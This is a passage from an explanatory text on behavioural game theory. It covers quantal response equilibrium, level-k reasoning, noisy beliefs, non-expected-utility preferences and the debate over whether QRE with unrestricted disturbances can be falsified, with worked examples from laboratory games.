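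In logit QRE, λ multiplies the payoffs, so quadrupling every payoff has the same effect as quadrupling λ. If λ is 1 in the original game, the model predicts that quadrupling the payoffs will reduce Up from 89% to 74% and Left from 31% to 13%, even though the Nash equilibrium doesn't change. McKelvey and colleagues varied the size of the payoffs without changing the Nash equilibrium, and their data gave "little support" to such predictions.

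Friedman (2022), in *Stochastic Equilibria*, shows that the problem goes beyond the logit form. He considers all versions of QRE in which better actions are more likely and an action becomes more likely as its payoff rises. Such a model can ignore a change of scale, or it can ignore a constant added to every payoff, but it can't ignore both and still explain the own-payoff effect. An older rule due to the psychologist Duncan Luce makes each action's probability proportional to its payoff. It gives an action worth 3 a probability of 75% against an action worth 1, and still does if both payoffs are ten times as large. But if the experimenter adds 10 to each, the probability falls to 54%. (Luce's rule also breaks down when payoffs are negative.)

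The evidence is mixed on whether people ignore the scale of payoffs. Friedman lists several studies that found no effect, including some on betting games and public goods, and others that found one, for example in centipede and ultimatum games. His impression is that the effects are usually small unless the payoffs grow enormously and the game requires several steps of reasoning.

### Thinking a limited number of steps ahead

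Level-*k* models assume that players choose perfectly given their beliefs but that those beliefs can be wrong, which is the reverse of QRE. A level-0 player, the exception, chooses at random. A level-1 player best responds to level 0, a level-2 player best responds to level 1, and so on. Beliefs can be wrong because every player above level 0 assumes that the others reason exactly one step less.

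These models explain the traveler's dilemma surprisingly well. A level-1 player assumes the other person is equally likely to name any number from 180 to 300. Raising their own number from *n* to *n* + 1 then changes their expected payoff by (300 − *n* − 2*R*)/121, where *R* is the penalty. With a penalty of 5, the change is positive until *n* reaches 290, so the player names 290 or 291. With a penalty of 180, the change is always negative, so the player names 180. Goeree and Holt found averages of 280 and 201 in the two games, whereas Nash equilibrium predicts 180 in both.

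In the matching game, a level-1 Row expects 4.5 from Up and 0.5 from Down, and plays Up. A level-2 Column anticipates this and plays Right, and a level-3 Row anticipates that and plays Down.

In the cognitive hierarchy model of Camerer, Ho and Chong, players instead believe that they face a mixture of all the lower levels, and they know the relative proportions of those levels (Rogers, Palfrey and Camerer, 2008, *Heterogeneous Quantal Response Equilibrium and Cognitive Hierarchies*). Columns at levels 0 and 1 play Left half the time, level 0 because they choose at random and level 1 because they are indifferent. If these two levels make up more than a fifth of the Columns at levels 0 to 2, the chance of Left is above 1/10, and the level-3 Row should now play Up.

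Without some noise, level-*k* models can again assign zero probability to some actions. In the traveler's dilemma with a penalty of 5, naming 299 is never worse than naming 300 and sometimes better, and no player above level 0 names 300. Many applications of level-*k* assume that level-0 players exist only in other players' imaginations. A single person who names 300 then reduces the model's likelihood to zero, even though the model describes most people far better than Nash equilibrium does. The cognitive hierarchy model avoids this by including actual level-0 players, which gives every action a positive probability. But those players ignore payoffs, like the random players in the researcher's usual correction to Nash equilibrium.

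Rogers and colleagues combine the two approaches. They let λ vary from person to person and consider two kinds of belief. In heterogeneous QRE, everyone knows the true distribution of λ. In truncated QRE, players know the true proportions of people up to some level of skill, but can't imagine anyone more skilled than that. One argument for truncated beliefs is that if players could work out what a more skilled player would do, they would generally want to do it too. If everyone except the random players becomes perfectly responsive to payoffs, truncated QRE turns into the cognitive hierarchy model.

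Rogers and colleagues then ran games in the laboratory, and the models fitted about equally well in most of them. In some games, the researchers found significant evidence that people differ in skill and underestimate the skill of others. Across all the games, they found clear evidence that choices are random but respond to payoffs.

### Perfect responses to noisy beliefs

In Friedman's model, noisy belief equilibrium, players always best respond, but their beliefs about their opponents vary at random. When an opponent plays an action more often, a player's beliefs must shift toward that action. Beliefs must also be unbiased, which in the two-action case means that a player overestimates the true frequency as often as she underestimates it.

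In the matching game, Row plays Up if its belief about Left is above 1/10, and Column plays Left if its belief about Up is below 1/2. If Column's true frequency of Left is above 1/10, more than half of Row's beliefs will be too, so Row will play Up more than half the time. The same reasoning for Column implies that, in equilibrium, Up is above 50% and Left is between 10% and 50%. Friedman's conditions on QRE give exactly the same region. He proves that the two theories restrict frequencies in the same way in any one matching game of this kind, so we couldn't distinguish noisy choices from noisy beliefs with data from a single game, however much we had.

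One way to get noisy beliefs is from small samples, as in the sampling equilibrium that Osborne and Rubinstein proposed in 2003. Suppose each player recalls five randomly chosen rounds of opponents' play, treats the sample as accurate, and best responds to it. Row plays Up if at least one of the five shows Left, and Column plays Left if at most two of them show Up. The frequencies that fit together are

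*p* = 1 − (1 − *q*)⁵ and *q* = (1 − *p*)⁵ + 5*p*(1 − *p*)⁴ + 10*p*²(1 − *p*)³,

which give 67% for Up and 20% for Left. The observed figures in the 90-cent game were 64% and 23%. With samples of three, the prediction is 64% and 29%, and with samples of seven it is 68% and 15%, so the result for Row doesn't depend much on the choice of five. It also doesn't depend on the size of the payoffs. Multiplying all of Row's payoffs by four, or adding a dollar to each, leaves the critical belief at 1/10.

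But noisy beliefs can't explain every mistake. In a prisoner's dilemma between selfish players, defecting is better whatever a player believes, so the model gives cooperation a probability of zero. It also gives zero probability to any action that would be a best response only to something a rational opponent would never do. Friedman notes that observing a single such action would be enough to reject the basic model, so he adds a small rate of random choice when he applies it to games of this kind. With that addition, the model can explain behaviour in the traveler's dilemma, as QRE can.

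### Asking players what they believe

Choice frequencies in one matching game can't distinguish the two theories, so Friedman and Ward tested them on people's stated beliefs as well as their choices. An experimenter who knows what Row believes can check separately whether Row responds sensibly to that belief and whether the belief matches what Column does. The payoffs were chances of winning a prize, measured in percentage points. Row could win *X* points by matching on Up and Left or 20 by matching on Down and Right, while Column won 20 for any mismatch.

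The data supported the predictions about direction. Players were more likely to choose an action when their beliefs made it more valuable. They also tended to think an action more likely in games where their opponents played it more often.

The predictions about levels failed, in different ways for the two roles. QRE requires players to choose the better action more often than the worse one. In every game, Row players chose the worse one more often over some range of beliefs. At these beliefs, the action with the higher expected payoff was also more likely to pay nothing. For example, if Row believes that Column will play Left 30% of the time in the game with rewards of 9 and 1, Up has the higher expected payoff but a 70% chance of paying nothing. Friedman and Ward attribute the failure to players valuing each additional point less than the one before.

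Noisy belief equilibrium requires unbiased beliefs, but the Column players' beliefs were clearly biased. Row players' choices were fairly close to half Up and half Down in all the games, but Column players tended to think that Row would overwhelmingly choose Up when *X* was large and Down when it was small. They expected Row to behave like a level-1 player. Row players seemed to anticipate this, and their beliefs about Column's choices were only slightly too close to 50%.

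Friedman and Ward also calculated how often players would have chosen each action with only one kind of noise. If everyone had best responded to their stated beliefs, or if everyone had held correct beliefs and chosen noisily, the frequencies would have differed considerably from the real ones. Noisy choice alone came closer for Row, and noisy beliefs alone came closer for Column. A researcher who assumes only one source of error will therefore misdescribe at least one of the players. The players got no feedback, so Column's bias might well shrink with experience.

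### A recent test with centipede games

In a centipede game, two players alternate between turns, and on each turn a player can pass or end the game by taking the larger share of a growing sum. In an example from Goeree and colleagues, the first player can end the game with $4 for herself and $1 for the other. If she passes, the second player can end it with $8 for himself and $2 for her. Both players know which turn is the last, and each does better by taking just before the other would, so in every Nash equilibrium the first player takes at once. Fewer than 10% of people do so in typical laboratory experiments.

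Hu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Method Effects in Centipede Games*, used these games to compare models of limited reasoning with QRE. Each person played six centipede games in three ways:

- moving turn by turn,
- choosing in advance the turn at which to take, or never to take,
- choosing in advance what to do at every turn, including turns that their own earlier choice would prevent them from reaching.

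Standard theory predicts the same result for all three methods. A version of the cognitive hierarchy model for games with several turns predicts a difference, because its level-0 players choose evenly among their available options. If a level-0 player has two turns and decides turn by turn, she takes at the first turn half the time. With the second method she chooses among three plans (take first, take second, never take), so she takes at the first turn only a third of the time. With the third method there are four plans, two of which begin with taking, so she again takes at the first turn half the time. People who reason further expect more passing under the second method, so they should wait longer before taking.

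Hu and colleagues found that all six games ended later under the second method, as predicted. They found no significant difference between the other two methods in five of the six.

The hierarchy model was less successful at predicting which games would show large effects and which small ones. Hu and colleagues compared it with agent QRE, the version of QRE from *Quantal Response Equilibria for Extensive Form Games* (1998), which applies noisy choice separately at each turn, and with a hybrid in which players reason to different levels and respond noisily to payoffs. The hybrid fitted best. It had to fit at least as well as the hierarchy model, which is the hybrid without noise. But it also explained the relative sizes of the effects, which the hierarchy model had got wrong.

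## What if players do not maximise expected utility?

Researchers who use QRE usually assume that players choose noisily but care only about expected money. But most people dislike risk. Expected utility can still account for this if each extra dollar adds less to a player's utility than the one before.

### Curved utility for money

A common formula is u(x) = x^(1−*r*). A player with *r* = 0 cares only about expected money, and a higher *r* means a stronger dislike of risk. In the matching game with rewards of 90 and 10 cents, Row is indifferent when *q* × 90^(1−*r*) = (1 − *q*) × 10^(1−*r*), so

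*q* = 1/(1 + 9^(1−*r*)).

At *r* = 0.44 this gives 23% for Left, which is what McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber observed. Goeree and colleagues estimated that value of *r* from a different game, so nobody chose it to fit this one. When the large reward is 40 cents instead of 90, the same *r* predicts 32%, and players chose Left 31% and 34% of the time in the two sessions.

The prediction for Row doesn't change. Column gets either 10 cents or nothing, so Column's attitude to risk makes no difference, as in O'Neill's card game. Column is still indifferent only if Row plays Up half the time, but Row played Up 64% of the time.

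Logit noise alone can shift Row's choices, but it couldn't match both players' choices with a single λ, whereas noise combined with curvature can. With *r* = 0.43, λ = 4.3 and 10 cents counted as one unit of utility, the equilibrium is 63% for Up and 25% for Left. This fit is weak evidence by itself, since it uses two adjustable numbers to match two frequencies. Stronger evidence is that Goeree and colleagues got nearly the same *r* from three sets of experiments (0.42, 0.43 and 0.44). Their noise estimates varied by a factor of fifteen, which they attributed to differences in payoff scales, players and procedures.

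Curvature may also explain why the size of payoffs seemed to matter so little. The combined model predicts almost no change in play when Row's payoffs are quadrupled. When McKelvey and colleagues quadrupled them, Up fell from 63% to 59% and Left stayed at about 25%.

Goeree and colleagues designed the following game, with payoffs in cents, to separate risk aversion from noise.

| | Left | Right |
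|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 200, 160 | 160, 10 |
| **Down** | 370, 200 | 10, 370 |

Up is Row's safe action and Left is Column's. If players care only about expected money, Column plays Left 47% of the time in the Nash equilibrium. In a QRE with independent, identically distributed disturbances, Column can't play Left more than half the time. If Column did, Down would be better than Up for Row, so Row would mostly play Down. Right would then be better for Column, so Column would mostly play Right, contradicting the assumption.

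Column players chose Left 65% of the time, and more than half the time in all six sessions. If Left were no more likely than Right, the chance of a majority for Left in all six would be at most 1 in 64. (This rejects only QRE with those particular disturbances, since Haile and colleagues showed that less restricted disturbances let it fit any pattern of play.) With *r* = 0.44, the model matches how often both players chose each action. The same people chose between lotteries built from the game's payoffs, and those choices gave a somewhat lower *r* of 0.31, which still predicts their play in the game quite well.

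Risk aversion can't be the whole explanation. Ochs paid his players in lottery tickets, each of which raised their chance of winning a fixed prize. An expected-utility maximiser values every extra percentage point of chance equally, however much she dislikes risk, so the estimate of *r* for his data should be zero, but it was 0.42. Goeree and colleagues conclude that the procedure failed to make players neutral towards risk. Friedman and Ward's players, who also earned chances of a prize, seemed to value each additional point less than the one before. Taken at face value, these results imply that the players weren't maximising expected utility, although some other departure from the model could produce the same estimates.

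### The independence axiom

Expected utility rests on an assumption called independence. Suppose a person likes lottery A at least as much as lottery B. Independence requires that she also like a 25% chance of A at least as much as a 25% chance of B, when each comes with a 75% chance of the same third lottery C. The same must hold for every other probability and every C.

Now suppose she is indifferent between A and B, and let C be B. Mixing B with B gives B, so independence makes her indifferent between B and any mixture of A and B. This is why a Row player who is indifferent between Up and Down is also indifferent between all mixtures of them. Mixed equilibria depend on this indifference.

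People often violate independence. In an experiment that Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, 80% of people preferred 3,000 for certain to an 80% chance of 4,000. But 65% preferred a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000. Each option in the second pair is a 25% chance of getting the corresponding option in the first pair, and otherwise nothing, so independence implies that people should make the same choice in both. This reversal is the common ratio effect, one form of the Allais paradox.

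Someone who violates independence may prefer a mixture of two equally good lotteries to either one alone, or may like the mixture less. *Equilibrium without Independence* (Crawford, 1990) reports an early experiment in which 45% of people's rankings violated independence. Of these, 59% were consistent with liking mixtures and 41% with disliking them. Someone who dislikes mixtures would pay to avoid tossing a coin between two lotteries she likes equally, which is a problem for Nash equilibrium when it requires players to randomise.

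### A Row player who dislikes mixing

Rank-dependent utility is a well-known alternative to expected utility. A person first transforms the chance of getting *at least* a certain amount, using a weighting function *w*, and then adds up the value. In the matching game with rewards of 9 and 1, taking utility to be money, a lottery is worth

*w*(chance of at least 1) + 8 × *w*(chance of 9).

If *w*(*P*) = *P*, this is expected money. Suppose instead that Row is a pessimist with *w*(*P*) = *P*², who treats a 50% chance as if it were 25%. Up is then worth 9*q*² and Down (1 − *q*)². These are equal when 3*q* = 1 − *q*, so *q* = 1/4, and each action is worth 9/16.

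If Row tosses a coin to choose between Up and Down, the chance of getting at least 1 is 1/2 and the chance of getting 9 is 1/8. The toss is worth 1/4 + 8/64 = 3/8, which is less than the 9/16 that either action is worth on its own. Row is therefore indifferent between Up and Down and strictly prefers either one to mixing. But Column will mix only if Row plays Up half the time, so the game has no Nash equilibrium, even in mixed strategies. Crawford shows that the same happens in other matching games with unequal rewards if a player dislikes mixing.

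Crawford's solution is to define equilibrium in terms of beliefs. The only requirement is that players give positive probability only to actions that are best replies for the opponent. In this example, Row simply picks an action, but Column doesn't know which one and believes that Up and Down each have probability 1/2. Row believes that Left has probability 1/4. Crawford proves that such an equilibrium exists in every finite game if preferences are continuous, and that it coincides with Nash equilibrium if nobody dislikes mixing.

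The change makes the theory harder to test with choices alone. The revised theory doesn't determine which best reply a player picks, so a Row player who always plays Up is consistent with it. To predict frequencies, the researcher has to assume that beliefs match the behaviour of a whole population, in which half of Row players choose Up and a quarter of Column players choose Left.

Even when the rules and payoffs stay the same, whether a Nash equilibrium exists can depend on the order in which a player imagines events. Dekel, Safra and Segal (1991), in *Existence and Dynamic Consistency of Nash Equilibrium with Non-expected Utility Preferences*, drop the assumption that people multiply probabilities together when one gamble follows another. Suppose Row imagines the coin landing first, followed by Column's move. However the coin lands, Row faces a lottery worth 9/16, so the toss is also worth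 9/16 and Row is willing to mix. If Row imagines Column moving first, the toss is again worth only 3/8, and the equilibrium disappears.

### Known and unknown preferences

Replacing expected money with the pessimist's weighting changes the prediction for Left from 10% to 25%. Both predictions are exact, so a researcher who knew *w* could reject the new theory as easily as the old one. Row's predicted frequency is the same under both theories, and the 64% in the 90-cent game would reject both.

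Other weighting functions move the prediction for Left in the opposite direction. Kahneman and Tversky concluded that people give small probabilities too much weight. *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (Echenique and Tserenjigmid, 2026) uses a curve of that type in simulations. If utility is money, this curve lowers the prediction for Left to about 4%. (Row then strictly prefers mixing, and a Nash equilibrium does exist.) Goeree and colleagues found that probability weighting combined with noise fits Ochs's data about as well as risk aversion does, but only if players give small probabilities too little weight. A researcher who took the weighting function from lottery experiments would have made a worse prediction than plain Nash equilibrium.

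The prediction can become a range if people's preferences differ. Suppose half of the Row players maximise expected money and the other half are pessimists. If Column plays Left 15% of the time, the first half play Up and the second half play Down, so Column is indifferent. The same is true at any frequency of Left between 10% and 25%. A researcher who doesn't know the size of the two groups can't narrow the range. But Row players as a whole must still choose Up half the time, whatever the distribution of their attitudes to risk, provided players care only about their own money, prefer more of it to less, and have correct beliefs.

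### When players don't know the odds

The pessimist knows the probability of Left and weights it oddly. A player might instead have no definite probability in mind, which economists call ambiguity. Rothe argues that a player faces ambiguity when the opponent may not be rational. James Dow and Sérgio Werlang (1994) modelled it with beliefs that can add up to less than one, where the shortfall measures how unsure the player is. Peter Klibanoff and Kin Chung Lo, also in the 1990s, gave players a range of probabilities and had them judge each strategy by its worst case. Klibanoff requires only that the range include what the opponent actually does. Lo's players rule out any action that is not a best reply for the opponent.

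Ambiguity can give a player a positive reason to mix. Suppose Row thinks the probability of Left could be anything from 5% to 30%. Playing Up with probability 10% gives an expected payoff of 0.9 whether Column plays Left or Right, and every other strategy has a lower worst-case expected payoff.

It can also explain the 90-cent game. Suppose the rewards are still 9 and 1, Row's range for Left is 10% to 30%, and Column's range for Up is 50% to 70%. If Row plays Up at least 10% of the time, the worst case is a 10% chance of Left, where every mix earns 0.9. Playing Up 64% of the time is therefore a best reply for Row, and by similar reasoning, playing Left 23% of the time is a best reply for Column. Each range includes the true frequency, so the observed play is an equilibrium by Klibanoff's rule.

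Unfortunately, the rule also permits many other frequencies. With these ranges, it permits any frequencies inside them, which cover 4% of the square of possible frequencies. If the researcher can't observe the ranges and puts no limits on them, it permits 40% of the square. For example, Row could play Up only 30% of the time when Column plays Left 80% of the time, because Row might fear that Left is much rarer than it is. This explanation therefore needs evidence about what players believe, which choice frequencies don't provide.

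### Choosing to be random

People sometimes seem to randomise because they want to. Agranov and Ortoleva (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, asked people to choose between pairs of lotteries and paid them for one randomly selected round. In one part of the experiment, people knowingly faced the same question three times in a row. Someone who gives different answers is in effect choosing a mixture of the two lotteries.

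In that part, 71% of people changed their answer at least once. When the repetitions were far apart and unannounced, 90% did. Almost all the changes were on questions where neither lottery was clearly better. For some questions people could also pay a small fee to let a simulated coin decide, and 29% did so at least once. In a questionnaire afterwards, 79% of those who had varied their answers to consecutive questions said they had done it deliberately, often mentioning hedging or diversification. Random answers were also more common among people whose other choices showed the Allais paradox, as one would expect if both come from violations of independence.

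Agranov and Ortoleva acknowledge that they can't rule out tastes that fluctuate from one question to the next, even over a few seconds. Later evidence conflicts. Manghi, Di Cagno and Coricelli (2025), in *Beyond Noise*, found the same persistent randomness and couldn't explain it by task difficulty. But Adeney, in *Motivating Mixtures*, designed an experiment to separate the competing explanations and found that ordinary stochastic choice accounted for most mixing, and a preference for mixtures for little. Agranov and Ortoleva (2022), in *Revealed Preferences for Randomization*, report that people want to randomise in games as well as in choices between lotteries, and that people who want to randomise in one setting tend to want to in others.

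Allen and Rehbeck (2021), in *A Generalization of Quantal Response Equilibrium via Perturbed Utility*, build such a desire into equilibrium. Let *U* be the expected payoff from Up and *D* the expected payoff from Down. Row chooses *p* to maximise

*pU* + (1 − *p*)*D* − (1/λ)[*p* ln *p* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*)].

The last term is a bonus for mixing, which is largest when *p* = 1/2. Setting the derivative to zero gives ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = λ(*U* − *D*), which is the logit rule. If Column has the same kind of preference, the equilibrium is identical to logit QRE.

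These preferences can move Row away from 50% because the taste for mixing applies to the actions rather than to the money they bring. Column therefore plays Left half the time when indifferent, as in logit QRE.

Allen and Rehbeck show that every QRE can be rewritten in this form, as a Nash equilibrium between players who do exactly what they want. The rewritten theory needs nothing unobserved. If the researcher knows λ, it predicts one point in the matching game, and data can reject it as easily as they reject ordinary Nash equilibrium. QRE becomes harder to reject when she has to estimate λ or allows other shapes for the disturbances. For example, Hoelzemann and colleagues rejected quantal response for 70% of their participants under the usual strong assumptions, but for only 30% when utility and errors could take flexible forms and differ between people.

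The general version of the theory permits some behaviour that QRE rules out. Suppose a player has three actions and the payoff from one of them rises. In a QRE, the player cannot then choose either of the other two more often than before. Allen and Rehbeck give an example in which the player chooses a second action more often too, at the expense of the third. The interpretation also matters for welfare, since people who like randomising would be worse off if they could no longer do it.

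### Testing independence when choices are noisy

Even testing expected utility on one person at a time, before moving on to games, requires assumptions about noise, because the same person often answers the same question differently.

Suppose someone chooses the certain 3,000 over the 80% chance of 4,000 on 80% of occasions. One explanation consistent with expected utility is that her utility function changes from occasion to occasion but always satisfies independence. She should then also choose the 25% chance of 3,000 over the 20% chance of 4,000 on 80% of occasions.

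The logit model gives a different answer. The second pair reduces both chances to a quarter of their values in the first, so the difference in expected utility also falls to a quarter. The odds in favour of the 3,000 option drop from 4 to 1 to about 1.4 to 1, so she should choose it 59% of the time. A researcher who observed 80% and 59% would reject expected utility under the first model but find that it fits perfectly under the logit model.

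Echenique and Tserenjigmid recommend asking only which option people choose more than half the time. Under both models, and many others, an expected-utility maximiser who favours the 3,000 option in the first pair should also favour it in the second. Kahneman and Tversky's result violates this prediction, since the share choosing the 3,000 option fell from 80% to 35%. Of 143 experiments in a recent survey, 79% show the common ratio effect if any drop counts, but only 41% if the majority must switch. In another 7%, the majority switches in the opposite direction.

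These figures depend partly on which lotteries the experimenters chose. Echenique and Tserenjigmid took one set of preferences that violates independence and found that only 383 of 3,645 combinations of prizes and probabilities produced a reversal. McGranaghan and colleagues (2024), who used a wider range of lotteries than earlier experimenters, found majority switches in each direction in about 10% of their experiments.

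A researcher could allow still more noise by letting the population contain people with different preferences and requiring only that they choose the option they intend at least half the time. Most of the 143 experiments are then consistent with expected utility. To see how much this weakens the test, Echenique and Tserenjigmid simulated 10,000 samples of noisy choices by people whose preferences strongly violate independence. The test based on majorities rejected expected utility in 9,727 of the samples, and the more permissive test in three.

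## Can a theory with unobserved disturbances still be rejected?

QRE can fit any frequencies of play strictly between zero and one if the researcher can choose the distribution of its disturbances after seeing the data. Haile and colleagues proved this for every finite game.

With no restrictions at all, the result would be obvious. Friedman and Mauersberger (2022), in *Quantal Response Equilibrium with Symmetry*, call QRE "completely vacuous" if players can respond to payoffs in any way whatever, since their response could simply be to play the observed frequencies. The theorem is more surprising because it restricts the disturbances quite heavily. They must have a mean of zero, and the researcher can also impose either of these conditions:

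- A player's disturbances are independent across actions, though their distributions may differ.
- A player's disturbances all have the same distribution, though they may depend on one another.

QRE can still fit any data if we assume only that the disturbances are independent, or only that they are identically distributed. Most applications assume both (i.i.d.), and the theorem doesn't cover that case.

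Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2005) point out in *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium* that the result would be trivial if the disturbances were not required to have zero mean, because the researcher could then explain any popular action by giving it a large enough average bonus.

### A proof for two actions

Suppose a player chooses action 1 in 90% of plays, even though it is worth 2 less than action 2. The researcher wants to explain this with disturbances that have a mean of zero and share the same distribution.

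She draws the disturbance of action 2, ε₂, uniformly from −15 to 15. The disturbance of action 1, ε₁, is the same draw plus 3. If the sum exceeds 15, she subtracts 30 to bring it back into the range. Haile and colleagues picture the range bent into a circle, so that 15 meets −15 and ε₁ is always 3 units further around than ε₂.

| Draw of ε₂ | Probability | ε₁ − ε₂ | Action 1's total minus action 2's |
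|---|---|---|---|
| −15 to 12 | 27/30 = 90% | 3 | 3 − 2 = 1 |
| 12 to 15 | 3/30 = 10% | −27 | −27 − 2 = −29 |

The player takes the action with the larger total, so she chooses action 1 exactly 90% of the time. The two distributions are also the same. ε₁ is spread evenly from −12 to 15 in the first row of the table and from −15 to −12 in the second, so overall it is uniform from −15 to 15 as well. Both means are therefore zero.

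In general, if the shift is δ and the range runs from −κ to κ, the player chooses action 1 with probability 1 − δ/(2κ). The shift has to be larger than the payoff gap, but the researcher can choose any κ above δ/2. With a shift of 3, the probability is 50% for a range of −3 to 3 and 99% for a range of −150 to 150.

Independent disturbances are even easier to construct. Let ε₂ always be zero, and let ε₁ be 3 with probability 90% and −27 with probability 10%. The difference between the disturbances has the same distribution as before, and only the difference matters when there are two actions. (QRE requires continuous disturbances, which these are not. Adding a small independent draw between −0.25 and 0.25 to every disturbance fixes this in both constructions without changing any choice.)

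With more actions, the researcher can use disturbances of very different sizes. Suppose a player chooses three actions 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. Action 1 gets an enormous disturbance that is positive half the time. Action 2 gets a smaller but still very large one that is positive 60% of the time, and action 3 gets a negligible one. The player takes action 1 when its disturbance is positive. In the remaining half of cases, she takes action 2 when its disturbance is positive, which is 60% of that half, or 30% of the time. She takes action 3 the other 20% of the time. The first two disturbances are so large that the payoffs never affect her choice.

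### From one player to a game

The equilibrium condition requires each player's frequencies to be a response to everyone else's, but this doesn't rule anything out. The researcher already knows those frequencies, so she can use them to calculate what each action is worth and then construct disturbances for each player separately.

In the matching game with rewards of 9 and 1, suppose Row plays Up 10% of the time and Column plays Left 20% of the time. Up is then worth 1.8 to Row and Down 0.8, but Row plays Down, the worse action, 90% of the time. Left is worth 0.9 to Column and Right 0.1, but Column plays Right, also the worse action, 80% of the time.

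To explain Row's choices, the researcher draws Up's disturbance uniformly from −10 to 10 and puts Down's 2 units further round the circle. Row then plays Down with probability 18/20. For Column, she draws Left's disturbance uniformly from −2.5 to 2.5 and puts Right's 1 unit further round, so Column plays Right with probability 4/5. Each player is responding to the other's true frequencies, so this is a QRE. These frequencies would be impossible with i.i.d. disturbances, because Row would have to play Up at least half the time.

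### Why the disturbances look contrived

The researcher had no reason to expect a range of −15 to 15 or a shift of 3. She got these numbers by working backwards from the payoff gap and the frequency she wanted to explain. If the payoffs or the frequency changed, she would generally need new disturbances.

The resulting behaviour is also odd. If the disturbances are errors, the player overrates the worse action by 3 nine times out of ten and underrates it by 27 the tenth time. Errors with a mean of zero can still favour one action, because one big error can cancel many small ones. When there are two actions, a more useful condition is that each is equally likely to have the larger disturbance, since the player would then choose the better action at least half the time.

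Quantal response equilibrium (QRE) allows even strange disturbances unless the researcher excludes them. To make the theory testable, she has to say which disturbances she considers reasonable before she looks at the data.

### How much a good fit proves

In Velez and Brown's terms, QRE with such loose restrictions is like the theory that allows the commuter's bus any delays at all. More data from the same game can't help reject it. After ten thousand plays of the matching game, a researcher who favours unrestricted QRE would only know more precisely which frequencies to fit. Data from several games don't help either if she can choose a new distribution of disturbances for each game, so tests across games have to hold something about the disturbances fixed.

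Researchers have often treated a good fit as strong evidence for QRE. Haile and colleagues note that formal tests are uncommon and that researchers often judge the fit of logit QRE by eye. The best-fitting QRE can't fit worse than Nash equilibrium, because Nash equilibrium is the special case without disturbances. Haile and colleagues quote Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), who wrote that QRE can nearly always account for which way people depart from Nash equilibrium, and that researchers should adopt it as their standard benchmark instead. Explaining the direction is a real achievement for QRE with i.i.d. disturbances, which predicts a direction in games like the matching game. But it is evidence for QRE and i.i.d. disturbances together, since QRE with looser disturbances could have explained the opposite direction too.

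Failures are just as hard to interpret. When QRE with i.i.d. disturbances doesn't fit the data, a researcher can reject QRE only if she is confident that the disturbances are i.i.d. When i.i.d. disturbances couldn't explain how often Column players chose the safe action, Goeree, Holt and Palfrey kept QRE and added risk aversion.

Haile and colleagues say that their theorem "implies no critique of the QRE notion" and that they aim to find better tests. In their 2018 primer, Goeree and colleagues call the concern about empirical content "irrelevant", because virtually all applications assume i.i.d. disturbances, and this assumption produces strong predictions even in an experiment with a single game. They also note that the same theorem applies to the logit and probit models that economists routinely use for individual decisions.

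They are right about how researchers use QRE, but this doesn't fully answer the objection. According to Haile and colleagues, researchers assume i.i.d. disturbances "for simplicity", and an assumption made for convenience is easy to give up when the data contradict it. If researchers then keep QRE and change the disturbances, the original test tested that assumption more than it tested the theory.

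### Falsifying a theory and identifying its unknowns

Falsifiability and identification are easy to confuse, but neither implies the other. An unknown quantity in a theory is identified if the data would reveal its value, assuming the theory is true. If the commuter's bus can have any delays, no bus share refutes the theory, but a share of 70% reveals that the delay exceeds ten minutes on exactly 30% of mornings. If delays exceed ten minutes on at most half of mornings, a share of 40% would refute the theory, but a share of 70% wouldn't reveal the average delay.

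The theorem does imply a failure of identification. Suppose a researcher knows that Row plays Up 64% of the time and Column plays Left 23% of the time, but doesn't know how much Row earns at Up and Left. For any amount, some disturbances would produce those frequencies. She therefore can't learn anything about the reward from these data, not even whether it is positive. This failure is worse than the usual one, as in the market entry models, where the data at least narrow the possibilities.

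Laboratory experimenters can ignore this problem because they set the payoffs, but it matters for a researcher inferring firms' profits or countries' preferences from their behavior. She can get an answer by assuming a distribution for the disturbances. Haile and colleagues cite a 1994 result by the economist Steven Berry that, for any given distribution, exactly one set of average payoffs fits the observed choices. (Only differences between payoffs matter, so she has to fix one of them in advance.) If she assumes logit disturbances with λ = 1, Row's 64% implies that Up is worth 0.58 more than Down. If she assumes λ = 0.1, the same 64% implies a difference of 5.8. She can't determine which λ is right from the frequency alone.

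### How much logit QRE rules out

Logit QRE is much more restrictive. According to Friedman and Mauersberger, it predicts a finite number of equilibria for any given λ. If the researcher has to estimate λ, the possible predictions generally form one or more curves in the space of frequencies.

In the matching game, the curve takes up none of the square's area, and the observed pair, 64% and 23%, is not on it. Two players with three actions each produce four independent frequencies to explain, and logit QRE with a common λ still permits only curves.

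In other games it permits nearly everything. One is the earlier game in which two players each get 2 for matching on A and 1 for matching on B. If both choose A with the same probability *p*, the logit formula requires

λ = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) / (3*p* − 1).

This gives a positive λ for every *p* below 1/3 or above 1/2. The model therefore rules out only frequencies between 1/3 and 1/2, where A is the better action but players choose it less than half the time. Any i.i.d. disturbances would rule out the same range, so the logit formula adds no further restriction.

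Haile and colleagues give a less obvious example, from a game that McKelvey and Palfrey studied. Each cell shows what Row wins from Column.

| | *B*₁ | *B*₂ | *B*₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ***A*₁** | 15 | 0 | −2 |
| ***A*₂** | 0 | −15 | −1 |
| ***A*₃** | 1 | 2 | 0 |

The only Nash equilibrium is *A*₃ and *B*₃. *A*₂ is dangerous for Row because it loses 15 if Column plays *B*₂, and *B*₁ is dangerous for Column for the same reason. Solving the logit equations with the same λ for both players gives these frequencies for Row:

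| λ | *A*₁ | *A*₂ | *A*₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 40% | 6% | 54% |
| 0.6 | 27% | 3% | 70% |
| 1 | 16% | 2% | 82% |
| 2 | 4% | 3% | 93% |

Once the noise is small enough for Row to avoid *A*₂, λ mainly controls how Row divides the remaining plays between *A*₁ and *A*₃. Some λ will fit almost any division in which *A*₃ is at least as common as *A*₁, and a much weaker assumption than logit already implies that ordering. The model will therefore almost certainly fit closely if people avoid *A*₂ and Column's behaviour mirrors Row's. Many other theories would also predict that people avoid *A*₂.

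Haile and colleagues recommend calculating all the frequencies a model could produce in a game before interpreting the model's fit. Researchers can then compare how much different theories exclude.

### Optimistic beliefs about the disturbances

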